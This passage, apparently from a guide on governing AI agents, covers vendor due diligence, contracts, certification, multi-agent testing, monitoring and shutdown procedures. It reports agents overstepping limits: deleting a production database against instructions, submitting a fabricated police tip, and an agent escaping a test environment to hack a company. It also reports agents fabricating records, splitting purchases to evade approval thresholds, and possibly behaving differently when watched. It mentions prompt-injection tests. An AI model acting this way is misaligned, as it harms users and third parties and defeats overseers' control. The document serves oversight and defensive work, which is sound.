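Letting an agent delete a production database is still unsafe, even though this recovery succeeded. A rollback can lose whatever people have entered since the last saved version, and the application may be unusable in the meantime. Lemkin's instruction to stop making changes was only text, which the agent could fail to follow. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and production databases. With this kind of staging, an agent works on a development copy and can make the same mistake without touching live data.

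### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved homicide. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carried them out. One page had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the site gave no description.

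According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the model's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and any destructive submission. Anthropic acknowledged that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The word "destructive" was also a poor guide, because a false tip can mislead an investigation and raise a family's hopes without destroying anything.

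The tip should count as conditionally reversible at best. Only the police could remove it from their records, and removing it would not have undone any action detectives had already taken because of it. Anthropic could have asked the police to discard the tip, but only after noticing it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted. The police heard about it on 7 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found the submission in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

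Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That is a fair description of the outcome, but the spam marking was not one of Anthropic's controls, so the outcome is little evidence of how well those controls worked. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

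This case is also the best argument for classifying actions by context rather than by tool. Submitting a web form can mean searching a catalogue, booking a table, applying for a visa or reporting a crime. Allowing all forms would let the false tip through, while requiring approval for all of them would send every catalogue search to a reviewer. A better rule would depend on the form's destination and content. It might let an agent submit search forms on listed sites but require approval for any form containing a statement of fact to a public authority.

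CodeBuddy handles computer commands in a similar way. An engineer can permanently approve a kind of command, such as one that fetches documentation from a website. If a later command fetches the same page but also writes an unexpected file, the system can require approval again. Context-based rules take more work to write than a list of tools, and they will miss some cases. When a test uses random websites, nobody can list the destinations in advance, so it is safer to use copies of the sites.

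### Harmless and irreversible, or ruinous and reversible

A sceptic could object that reversibility is the wrong way to classify actions. A duplicate delivery notice can't be unsent, but it does no harm. A wrong setting that breaks a shop's checkout can be reversed in a minute, but if the shop sells €20,000 worth of goods an hour and nobody notices for three hours, it could lose €60,000. A scheme that sends the notice to a reviewer and lets the agent change the setting alone is reviewing the less harmful action.

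The objection is right about these cases, so the reversibility class should set only the starting point. For a reversible action, the deployer can estimate the loss per hour and multiply it by the hours it would take to notice and undo a mistake. If the estimated loss is too high, the agent needs approval or a smaller trial. Applying the checkout change to 1% of customers first would cut the likely loss from €60,000 to about €600.

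For an irreversible action with little at stake, a cap can replace approval. The furniture shop's refund agent, for example, pays refunds of up to €200 without asking anyone, within a total cap of €5,000 a day.

Even with all these adjustments, reversibility is worth considering alongside severity, because a deployer often has to guess how severe the harm could be. Whoever wrote the instructions for Anthropic's test evidently didn't foresee that a form could reach a homicide investigation. A company can more easily find out whether it can restore a database or withdraw an order, because it can try. A reversible action also leaves it a chance to limit the damage if its estimate of the harm is wrong.

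The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to prioritise reversibility, resilience and risk containment over efficiency until security practices and standards mature. This is good advice for actions an agent has never taken. For a routine action with thousands of recorded results, the deployer has a much better idea of how much harm mistakes do, and a spending cap will often protect the deployer as well as a reviewer would.

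## What can due diligence and contracts establish about a vendor's agent?

A buyer can enforce a spending cap through its own payment system, whoever built the agent. Other protections, such as a warning before the model changes, depend on the vendor. Due diligence means the checks a buyer makes on a vendor and its product, before signing and while the contract runs. It can show how one version of an agent behaves on the cases the buyer tries. A contract can require the vendor to announce changes and to pay for some failures.

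Suppose the furniture shop is still deciding whether to buy its refund agent from Vendor A, with the same limits of €200 per refund and €5,000 a day.

### Questions before signing

How much checking an agent needs depends on what it can do. ISACA (2025), a professional association for IT auditors, reports a six-step process by two of its members, Mary Carmichael and Dooshima Dabo'Adzuana. It starts with whether the company should buy at all and ends with how to leave the vendor, and the checks increase with the system's impact. Checking an agent that only answers questions about delivery times might take an afternoon, while an agent that pays refunds needs more work.

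The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* lists questions for buyers of security tools to ask AI vendors. Most of the questions suit any agent. The table below adapts several of them to the shop's purchase and adds others.

| Subject | Question for Vendor A | Good evidence | Weak answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model and subcontractors | Which model runs the agent, and which other companies handle our data? | A bill of materials with the model's version, and a dated list of subcontractors | "We use leading AI models" |
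| Permissions | What is the least access the agent can work with? | A demonstration with a key that can't pay more than €200 | "It needs an administrator account" |
| Test results | How often does it pay a refund that our policy forbids? | Individual results on the shop's own past cases | "98% accuracy", with no description of the cases |
| Incident history | What has gone wrong for other customers, and how did you find out? | Dated reports with the cause, the time to detection and the repair | "We have never had an incident" |
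| Logs | Can you reconstruct one refund from start to finish? | A live reconstruction of a test refund, including the records read and the tools called | A transcript of the chat |
| Data use | Do you keep our customers' messages or train models on them? | Contract wording with a deletion period that also binds subcontractors | "We take privacy seriously" |
| Changes | What can you change without our agreement, and how will we hear about it? | Notices that Vendor A sent to customers before earlier changes | A link to the release notes |

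A clean incident history is weak evidence because the vendor may not have looked for incidents. Due diligence should also cover incidents at the company that makes the model. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). A vendor that builds on OpenAI's models should be able to explain whether the cause of that incident affects its own product.

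The Directorate asks whether the AI can explain its reasoning in a way that staff can audit. A vendor could answer by showing the reasoning the model writes out as it works, but that text may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures agents, argues in its *Response to Consultation* that such text can give false assurance. It recommends relying on records of what the agent read, which tools it called, which permissions it used and what happened next. For a refund agent, it is better to ask the vendor to show how it would reconstruct events after an incident, as the Directorate also does.

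Some vendors won't have good answers. IMDA advises buyers to ask for features such as narrowly limited access keys, a separate identity for each agent and logs of tool calls. If these are missing, the buyer can choose another vendor or give the agent a smaller job. If Vendor A can't log tool calls, for example, the shop could let the agent draft refund decisions and have staff make the payments.

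### The shop's own trial

The Australian Signals Directorate warns that vendors' claims and demonstrations don't show how a tool will perform in a real environment, and advises buyers to test it in their own. The shop can connect the agent to a copy of its order system and replay 200 past refund requests for which staff already know the right answers. The trial has to use the version and settings that the shop will buy. Staff should also set the pass mark before the trial, because a team that already likes a product will excuse its mistakes.

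Even if the agent pays no forbidden refunds in 200 representative cases, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. If the shop receives 1,000 requests a month, that rate would mean 15 wrong refunds a month, costing up to €3,000.

Past requests also contain few attempts to cheat, so the shop should add some to the test. A customer could claim that a manager has already approved the refund, send a photo containing a hidden written instruction to pay, or request a refund for the same lamp twice. The shop should also disconnect the order system halfway through a request to see whether the agent stops or guesses.

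AIUC gives a similar example, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. It separates evidence that a control exists, such as a screenshot of the payment limit, from evidence that the control works, such as a test of whether someone can get past the limit. Vendors can easily supply the screenshot, so buyers should insist on the test. AIUC leaves the final decision to the buyer, since only the buyer can decide how much risk to accept.

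### Contract terms for agents

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) suggests that contracts should restrict the use of the buyer's data for training, grant audit rights, set continuity requirements and state who is responsible for what. A contract for an agent also has to cover changes in the agent's behaviour.

| Term | Risk it addresses | What the shop might ask for |
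| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice of changes | Vendor A changes the agent after the shop has approved it | 30 days' notice, with the old version still available for retesting |
| Access to logs | The shop can't find out why a refund went wrong | An export of every tool call and payment within one day |
| Control of new features | An update gives the agent new powers | New actions stay off until the shop turns them on |
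| Incident reports | The shop learns of a theft too late to limit it | A first report within 24 hours of a suspected incident |
| Subcontractors | An unknown company handles customers' data | A list of names, notice of additions and a right to leave |
| Liability | A failure costs more than Vendor A has to pay | A limit based on how much the agent can spend |
| Exit | The shop can't leave without interrupting refunds | Three more months of service and an export of its data |

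A clause requiring **notice of changes** covers only what the contract defines as a change, so one that mentions only the model won't cover an edit to the agent's instructions. AIUC lists many other changes that should trigger a reassessment, including changes to safety settings, data sources, tools, permissions, memory and the number of customers served. Repeating every test after every change would be too much work, so AIUC recommends retesting only what the change could affect. For example, the shop can rerun just the photo cases if Vendor A updates the software that reads photos, but it should rerun all 200 cases if Vendor A replaces the model.

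The clause also needs an exception for urgent security fixes, which Vendor A should install at once and report the same day. Vendor A can't give more notice than it gets, and no vendor with an agent built on Fable 5 could have given its customers 30 days' warning of the model's withdrawal. The contract should specify what happens if the model is withdrawn. The agent could stop and leave refunds to staff, or switch to a replacement the shop has already tested.

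If **incident deadlines** start only when the vendor confirms an incident, the vendor can investigate for weeks before telling anyone. Salesloft's first notice about Drift asked customers to reconnect the product without mentioning stolen tokens, so the contract should also require reports to include which keys and data are at risk and what the shop should do.

**Liability** limits in software contracts are often set at a year's fees. If the shop pays Vendor A €2,000 a month, the limit would be €24,000, and an agent that wrongly paid out its full €5,000 a day would exceed it in five days. A higher limit is little help if Vendor A is a start-up with no money, so the shop should also ask whether the vendor has insurance that covers the agent's actions. Even then, the shop only gets a claim for compensation, so it still relies on its own daily cap to limit the loss.

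### During the contract and at its end

An organization needs someone to read the notices. According to IMDA, the team that built a report-drafting application at the accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore also watches for model changes and manages the updates, so users don't have to. A small organization could give this job to the agent's owner.

Suppose Vendor A announces in the fourth month that the agent can now offer store credit. The feature stays off, as the contract requires, while the shop reviews it. The €5,000 cap works through the shop's payment key, but store credit doesn't use that key, so the agent could give away any amount. The shop needs a separate limit on store credit before it turns the feature on.

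The vendor's monthly report may not show problems like this. Customer satisfaction, for instance, may go up when an agent pays refunds too readily. It is more useful to compare the agent's log with the payment company's records each month and look into any refund that appears in only one.

The shop should also plan for leaving the vendor. ISACA asks how the buyer will revoke the vendor's access and whether there is a process for returning or destroying data. The shop should export its logs first, then cancel the agent's access to payments, orders and email, and close the account last. It needs a deletion date and confirmation that the subcontractors have deleted their copies too, so "We delete data in line with our policy" is a weak answer.

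The Australian Signals Directorate also asks how portable an AI capability is if the buyer changes vendors. The shop can reuse its refund policy and its 200 test cases with any vendor. It may have to rewrite rules that staff entered in a format only Vendor A's product can read, so it should keep a plain-language copy of them.

### What small buyers can rarely get

A small shop usually has to accept the vendor's standard contract. It probably can't get its own audit of the vendor, a veto over subcontractors, a higher liability limit or the right to stay on an old model. This is partly because it has little bargaining power and partly because a vendor with thousands of customers can't easily run a different version for each.

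Features the vendor already offers to every customer are more realistic. These may include email alerts about changes, a public list of subcontractors, a log export and a switch for new features. Paying monthly also helps, because a customer who can leave in 30 days has less need to negotiate exit terms.

The shop can replace some of the missing terms with its own checks. For example, if it can't get notice of changes, it can run 20 of its test cases every night. If an unannounced update makes the agent fail 10% of cases, the shop has about an 88% chance of seeing at least one failure on the first night (1 − 0.9²⁰). An update that makes the agent fail only 1% of cases would probably go unnoticed for several days.

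Three US federal banking regulators recognise this imbalance in their June 2023 guidance for banks on third-party relationships. They advise a bank with little negotiating power to work out what risk the missing terms leave and whether it can accept it. If it can't, it can use another vendor or do the work itself. The regulators also note that banks may get better terms by negotiating as a group, which a trade association of shops could also try.

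### How financial rules treat outsourcing

Financial regulators had rules for outsourcing long before AI agents. The 2023 US guidance covers the whole vendor relationship, from planning and due diligence through the contract and monitoring to termination. A bank remains responsible under the guidance for any activity it outsources, so it can't answer a regulator's question about a refund by blaming its vendor.

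Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have contracts with their technology suppliers that cover, among other things, where data is processed, how the firm gets it back, help during incidents and the right to terminate. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also provide for audits and a transition period when it ends.

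These rules give financial firms bargaining power that the furniture shop lacks, because a vendor that refuses the terms can't sell such services to them. The shop could ask for the version of the contract that Vendor A offers to banks. But the Act predates today's agents, and its notice rule may miss changes in how they make decisions. For critical or important functions, suppliers must report developments that could materially affect their ability to provide the service at the agreed level. If a new model keeps the service running but starts refusing valid refunds, the supplier may not have to report the change unless the agreed service level covers the accuracy of decisions.

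The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, addressed AI more directly in a June 2026 draft that listed 12 practices for financial firms. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the practice on outside suppliers covers performance, transparency, data quality, business continuity and supply chain concentration. AIUC adds that it discusses pooled audits, in which several customers share the cost of examining one vendor. Pooling would suit small firms that can't afford an audit alone.

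The final version, published on 15 October, calls for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. The Express Tribune reports that the Board also removed a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and instead warned that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This correction is sensible for due diligence too, because a good record on ordinary cases is weaker evidence of how an agent will judge unusual ones than it would be for a person. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) states that the Board's work creates no legal obligations, so any duty has to come from national regulators.

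### What each kind of assurance covers

Vendor A may offer certificates in place of answers. These examine different things, and several of them leave out the agent.

| Kind of assurance | What it examines | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questionnaire | What the vendor reports about itself | Whether the answers are true |
| SOC 2 report | The vendor's controls over security and, if it chooses, areas such as privacy | How the agent behaves |
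| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the vendor manages AI across the organisation | Whether a particular agent works safely |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Controls on a named agent, with technical tests | Tools, versions and uses outside the certificate's scope |
| Independent evaluation | Whatever the evaluator and its client agree to test | The buyer's own settings, unless the buyer commissions it |
| Buyer's own trial | The agent with the buyer's data, policy and permissions | The vendor's internal security, rare failures and later versions |

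In a SOC 2 examination, an outside accountant assesses the vendor's controls. A Type 1 report covers their design on one date. A Type 2 report is much more useful because it also covers whether they worked over a period of months. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and accredited bodies certify companies against it. Vendor A could have both a SOC 2 report and ISO/IEC 42001 certification and still sell an agent that pays anyone who sounds upset, because neither guarantees how the agent will behave.

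The shop's trial, by contrast, could show whether the agent handles refunds well but not how Vendor A stores the shop's access keys. The Drift theft was a failure to secure such keys, so a trial of the chatbot could not have predicted it. For a refund agent, the best inexpensive combination is probably a recent Type 2 report and the shop's own trial.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six model makers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitments are voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Buyers may not see the results, and even a published audit of a model maker's internal controls wouldn't show how Vendor A has set up its refund agent.

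### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

AIUC launched AIUC-1 in 2025 to cover risks that SOC 2 leaves out, such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. The security executive Lenny Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits. Quarterly tests suit products that change often, although Vendor A could still replace its model the day after a test.

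Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). AIUC first looks for gaps in the vendor's controls and helps close them. It then tests the agent with simulated attacks, including prompt injections and attempts to trigger unsafe tool calls. An outside auditor examines the evidence, and AIUC issues the certificate. Schellman was the first firm AIUC authorised to do these audits, and the standards body BSI now does them too, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

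Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides what to certify. Vendor A could certify an agent that answers questions and sell the shop one that also pays refunds. The vendor also chooses its auditor, which gives auditors a reason to be quick and easy to work with.

The most serious concern is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Schellman says AIUC also helps vendors fix the weaknesses it later tests for. Schellman describes its own role as independent and free of conflicts of interest, but it earns money from the audits.

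AIUC's defence is that it loses money if the agents it insures fail. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance creates financial incentives to reduce risk. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* similarly argues that AI developers have a conflict of interest when they choose their own safety auditors, and that compulsory liability insurance would instead have risk assessed by insurers with their own money at stake. This is an advantage over an auditor that gets paid whatever happens, but the incentive extends only to losses the policy covers. If the policy excludes small claims, thousands of wrongly refused €40 refunds would cost the insurer nothing.

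AIUC itself tells regulators that certificates should inform but never replace a buyer's judgment, and that relying on a few certifiers could create false confidence across many firms at once. The shop should therefore treat an AIUC-1 certificate as useful evidence that someone tested the agent. It should also check that the certificate names the product, model version and tools it is buying, and ask for the latest quarterly results. Zeltser also advises looking closely at the tests for safety and effects on society, because documents alone can satisfy some of those requirements.

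### Do these checks predict incidents?

A certificate predicts incidents only if certified agents have fewer of them than similar uncertified agents. AIUC-1 is too new to have much of a record, and a fair comparison would need many agents. Suppose 4% of uncertified agents have a serious incident each year and certification cuts that to 2%. A study would need more than 1,100 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year.

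Even if agents from certified vendors clearly had fewer incidents, certification might not be the reason. Careful vendors are probably more likely to seek certificates, and their agents might have had fewer incidents anyway. This matters more to a regulator considering compulsory certification than to a buyer choosing between vendors, who would still learn something from a certificate that only identified the careful ones.

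Companies also report incidents in different ways, if they report them at all. AIUC proposes a common classification that records the source of each failure, the harm, how long the failure went unnoticed and which control limited the loss. It would include near misses, which are more frequent than serious incidents and would make patterns visible sooner.

The shop can at least check whether its trial was a good predictor of the agent's behavior in real use. If the agent paid no forbidden refunds in 200 test cases but pays 40 in its first 1,000 real requests, the test cases were too easy or the agent has changed. The shop should then lower the daily cap while it finds out which, and add the 40 failures to its tests.

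## How can a system of several agents be tested and monitored?

The furniture shop's 200 test cases cover its refund agent working alone, so they don't show what happens when the photo-checking agent gives it a wrong answer, or when the purchasing agent acts on a report drawn from the refund agent's log. To test these interactions, the shop has to run all six agents together, with the instructions, permissions, tools and shared records they will have in real use. It also needs pass criteria for the whole system, such as keeping total refunds under the daily cap and giving each customer what they originally asked for.

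### Four stages of testing

An earlier Gradient Institute report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), recommends testing in four stages, each with more exposure to real harm than the one before. The report covers organisations that control all their own agents.

| Stage | What runs | At the furniture shop | What it may miss |
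| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | The real agents in a simplified, invented setting | Invented customers send a surge of complaints | Whatever the setting leaves out |
| Sandbox | The agents with realistic data but no live connections | The agents use a copy of the order system and a fake payment service | Requests that only real customers would think of |
| Limited pilot | A small share of real work, closely supervised | The agents handle 5% of refunds, and staff check every payment | Failures that appear only when supervision drops |
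| Wider use | All the work, with monitoring | Staff check a sample of payments | Failures that nobody thought to look for |

Results from successive stages should agree. If 1% of refunds go wrong in the simulation and 6% in the sandbox, the shop should find out why before it lets the agents deal with real customers.

Because simulations leave things out, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. With a factor of three, a 1% rate becomes an expected 3% in use, or 30 failures in 1,000 requests. The right factor depends on how closely the simulation resembles the real setting, so choosing it is a matter of judgment.

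They also warn that close supervision during a pilot can hide coordination problems. The shop could run the last weeks of the pilot with only the supervision it plans to keep afterward.

### Planting a fault

Some failures are too rare to wait for, so testers cause them on purpose. In fault injection, they break one part of a system and see whether the other parts contain the damage or make it worse.

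Reid and colleagues' 2025 report gives the example of a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" in a chart as "105K units". The procurement agent relies on the forecast and places rush orders for ten times the material needed. To test for this, the company plants the wrong number in a sandbox and adds up the cost of the extra materials, overtime and shipping. It also times how long a manager takes to trace the problem back to the forecast.

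The company can test the system by running the same week twice, once with the correct number and once with the wrong one. If materials cost €20 per unit and no agent flags the error, it adds €1.89 million to the order. If the procurement agent compares the forecast with past orders and stops, the error adds nothing. The company should also try a genuine tenfold order, because a system that blocks every large order would pass the first test.

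In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used paired runs to study six arrangements of agents, built with three models from Alibaba's Qwen family. They measured how much of a change in each agent's input appeared in its output, then combined the measurements to predict the effect on the final answer. As a simplified example, if one agent passes on 80% of an error and the next passes on half of what it receives, 40% of the original error reaches the final answer.

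The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. They also helped with repairs: giving retrieved evidence to the agent that the method picked out raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval, while the models processed 16% more text. Such predictions could help testing take fewer resources, but the experiments used question-answering tasks, and agents that choose their own tools and partners will probably be harder to predict.

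Messages between agents can also fail. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 29,000 tests in which they dropped, delayed or damaged messages. Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in a failed task. About a fifth of the failures with complete detection records gave no immediate warning, and this rose to 76.2% when part of a message was missing. A test that only crashes agents would therefore miss some of the failures that are hardest to notice.

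The arrangement of the agents mattered more than the model. With faults present, a flat arrangement completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with about 3% for a sequence or a hierarchy. Most of the advantage came from cases where a later agent could get the evidence by another route. Switching to the flat arrangement fixed 19% to 27% of failed tasks, while switching models fixed less than 5%. At the furniture shop, letting the refund agent open the customer's original photo might therefore help more than buying a better model, though it wouldn't help if the photo itself were the wrong one.

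Each planted fault needs an expected response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that an orchestrator should retry and then escalate if an agent is too slow, and reassign the task if an agent crashes. An agent that receives a badly formed message should return an error instead of guessing what it meant.

### Why a passed test may not hold

The number of possible interactions grows quickly as agents are added. A system of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten agents have 45. Even testing every pair can miss failures that involve three or more agents. In the earlier example, four purchasing agents could each spend 5,000 from a shared budget of 12,000. Every pair passes because two agents can spend at most 10,000, but three can spend 15,000 and exceed the budget.

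Ten agents can also form 120 groups of three, and 1,013 groups of two or more in all. No company will test every group, so testing should start with the agents that share a budget, a record or a chain of handoffs. The inventory's map of connections shows these links.

Results also vary between runs, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. If a system fails in 2% of runs, a single test run will probably miss the problem. The company needs about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

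Agents adapt to what has already happened, so a short test may end before a failure develops. Reid and colleagues describe an example in their 2026 report on the AI Village, a public experiment run by the project AI Digest. In mid-2025, while four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. The agents took the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The group included models from different companies, so variety alone didn't prevent the failure.

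Agents also change between versions. If each of ten agents has two versions, the system has 1,024 possible combinations. A new tool or a reworded instruction also counts as a change, and Reid and colleagues suggest rewording the instructions during testing to see whether the results hold.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may also behave differently during a test. Testers can check for this by repeating a test and changing only whether the instructions say the agent is monitored. If the agent follows the refund policy only when told it is monitored, the earlier test results are a poor guide to how it will behave in real use.

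### What to monitor once the agents are running

Monitoring should start with **totals across all agents**. At the furniture shop, refunds, store credit and discounts all give money away, so software should add them together, whichever agent issued them.

The shop should also monitor the chain of delegation behind each action. Every payment must trace back to a customer's request or an employee's instruction. Software can raise an alert if the chain has a gap, is unusually long, or includes an agent with more authority than the one that delegated the task to it.

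Unusual message volume can reveal agents stuck in a loop, as in the cybersecurity agencies' replanning scenario. Messages per completed task are a better measure than total messages, which also rise on a busy day. If a refund normally takes 12 messages and suddenly takes 60, someone should investigate. Counting messages doesn't detect missing content, so software also has to check that each message contains the required fields.

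Finally, many agents may change their behaviour at once. If all 20 copies of the refund agent start approving more claims on Tuesday morning, the cause could be a damaged delivery or a faulty update to the agents. The shop can tell which by testing the copies on a few old claims with known answers. If they get those wrong, the update is the more likely cause.

### Logs that connect the agents

Linked logs give each task an identifier that stays with it as it passes from agent to agent. Each log entry also records which step led to it, so an investigator can reconstruct the whole sequence. Here is an invented example for one refund.

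| Step | Agent | Started by | What the log records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Triage, copy 3 | Customer | Passed on a claim for a damaged chair, €180 |
| 2 | Refund, copy 7 | Step 1 | Asked for a check of the photo |
| 3 | Photo checking, copy 2 | Step 2 | Replied "damage unclear" |
| 4 | Refund, copy 7 | Step 3 | Recorded "damage confirmed" and paid €180 |

The photo-checking agent's log shows a reasonable answer, and the payment log shows a refund within the limit. The mistake becomes visible only when someone reads steps 3 and 4 together.

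In 2026, Reid and colleagues recommended recording what each agent inferred from a message as well as the message itself. This helps investigators find where a false claim began. Since an agent's written reasoning can be misleading, the log also needs independent records of payments and file changes. In the AI Village, a record of who created the contact file and where its contents came from would have shown that they had no source.

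### Turning policies into rules that software enforces

Logs help after a mistake, while some rules have to work before an action takes effect. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a method for getting from a broad governance standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, to a rule of this kind. Someone first rewrites the requirement as seven specific parts. This is how one of Koch's examples, a purchase that needs approval, might look at the furniture shop:

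| Part of the rule | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Who or what acts | The purchasing agent, or a sub-agent it starts |
| Action | Place an order |
| What the action affects | The shop's money |
| Condition | The order is above €5,000 |
| Decision | Send it to a person for approval |
| Evidence | The approval, the requester's identity and the time |
| Owner | The head of purchasing |

The next step is to decide whether software can enforce the rule while the agent runs. According to Koch, a rule is a good candidate if the harm must be prevented in advance, software can observe the relevant facts, and the rule is precise and needs little judgment. It also helps if mistakes are hard to undo and the log can show clearly what happened. The approval rule meets these conditions, but a requirement to rank suppliers fairly does not, so Koch relies on careful design, regular audits and human review of exceptions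 for that requirement.

The rule in the table would still let three orders of €4,000 go through without approval. The 2025 Gradient report describes the same problem in a hypothetical company where one agent keeps splitting purchases into orders of $9,999 to stay below an approval threshold. The shop can prevent this by applying the €5,000 limit to the combined value of all orders placed with the same supplier that week, whichever agent placed them.

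Koch's method is useful mainly because it requires a company to name the evidence and the owner, which policies often leave out, but Koch has not tested it in practice. Some evidence supports checking actions as they happen. In research that Koch cites, a system called ToolSafe reduced harmful tool calls under attack by 65% on average, though many still got through, and agents completed about 10% more of their harmless tasks.

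### Circuit breakers and shutdown

A deployer can build circuit breakers into its own system, just as a marketplace can apply them to every agent that uses it. These circuit breakers might limit how quickly agents act, how often they use a tool or how much they spend in total.

The refund agent's cap of €5,000 a day still allows a loss of €10,000 over a weekend. Suppose the shop adds a breaker that stops all refunds once they reach €1,000 in an hour, and only a person can turn them back on. If the agent suddenly starts approving everything, the loss might stop at €1,000. But if the agent wrongly pays out €200 an hour, the shop loses €4,800 a day without reaching either limit. To catch that, the shop has to compare refunds with a normal day's total.

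A lower threshold would catch more failures but also stop more legitimate refunds. The shop can replay last year's payments to see how often each threshold would have triggered and whether something had gone wrong on those days.

Stopping an agent also has to stop the sub-agents it started. Software outside the agents can use the linked logs to find them, then take these steps:

1. Block all of them from starting new agents.
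2. Cancel their access keys.
3. Tell each one to stop, and force any that are still running after a minute to close.
4. Hold their unfinished tasks for staff, so that another agent doesn't pick them up.

The order matters because an agent that can still start others might replace the ones the shop has just shut down. To test the procedure, the shop can have an agent start three sub-agents, have one of those start a fourth, and then crash the original agent. After a minute, none of the four sub-agents should be running, and none of their keys should work.

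### Testing a vendor's agent

The shop can't look inside its vendors' agents, but it can control what they receive and what happens to their answers. For example, it can replace the photo-checking agent with a simple program that always replies "damage confirmed", which shows whether the refund agent relies on that answer too much. This doesn't require the vendor's help. The shop can also make the program respond slowly, leave out a field or stop altogether.

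The shop can't plant an error between two agents inside the vendor's product, and may not know those agents exist. It also can't confirm that the vendor's hidden sub-agents have stopped, only that they have lost access to the shop's systems. The shop should ask the vendor for its own test results on both points.

An update that improves one agent can make the whole system worse. Suppose the photo-checking agent used to answer "unclear" for blurry pictures, and the new version answers "minor damage likely". The new answer may be more accurate, but the refund agent might now pay claims that it used to send to staff.

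The shop should therefore retest the updated agent alone, then with the refund agent, and then with the returns-report and purchasing agents further along the chain. If the vendor keeps both versions available, the shop can send copies of real requests to the new one and compare the answers without acting on them.

### Testing with another organisation

Two companies can test their agents together without revealing how the agents work. Each keeps its agent on its own servers and connects it to a shared test environment with invented customers, orders and price limits. The companies exchange only the messages the agents would normally send and the results they have agreed to share, such as whether both sides recorded the same delivery date. Each company can also cryptographically sign its part of the test log, which commits it to that version of events.

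Testing companies' agents against each other can reveal secrets even when the prices are invented. If a buyer's agent negotiates with a supplier's agent 500 times, the supplier may learn when the buyer's agent tends to give in. The companies could have a neutral party run the negotiations and report only the failures. Testing how the agents handle cancellations, delays and misunderstood terms carries less of this risk.

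In 2025, Swift, the international payments network, ran a trial with 13 banks to improve fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Reid and colleagues use it as an example of organisations working together while protecting private information. The trial is good evidence that competitors will join such an exercise, but it doesn't show how their agents would behave together. Reid and colleagues also cite plans by ARIA, a British research funding agency, as part of work on environments where agents compete and collaborate.

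If a supplier refuses to take part, the shop can build its own imitation of the supplier's agent. The test results then depend on how closely the imitation matches the real agent's behaviour.

### When one model judges another

Thousands of test runs produce more text than people can read, so companies often use another language model to grade them. That model may make the same mistakes as the agents it grades. Reid and colleagues cite research on more than 350 models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

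Judges can also misread conversations between agents. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examines an experiment in which three agents planned a trip and researchers gave the booking agent the wrong destination. When the other agents reported the mistake, the judge counted their reports as hallucinations. A company that relied on such a judge might penalise the agents that catch errors.

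Even an accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs contain a failure, and the judge catches 90% of failures but also flags 5% of good runs. It will flag about 59 runs, only nine of which contain a failure.

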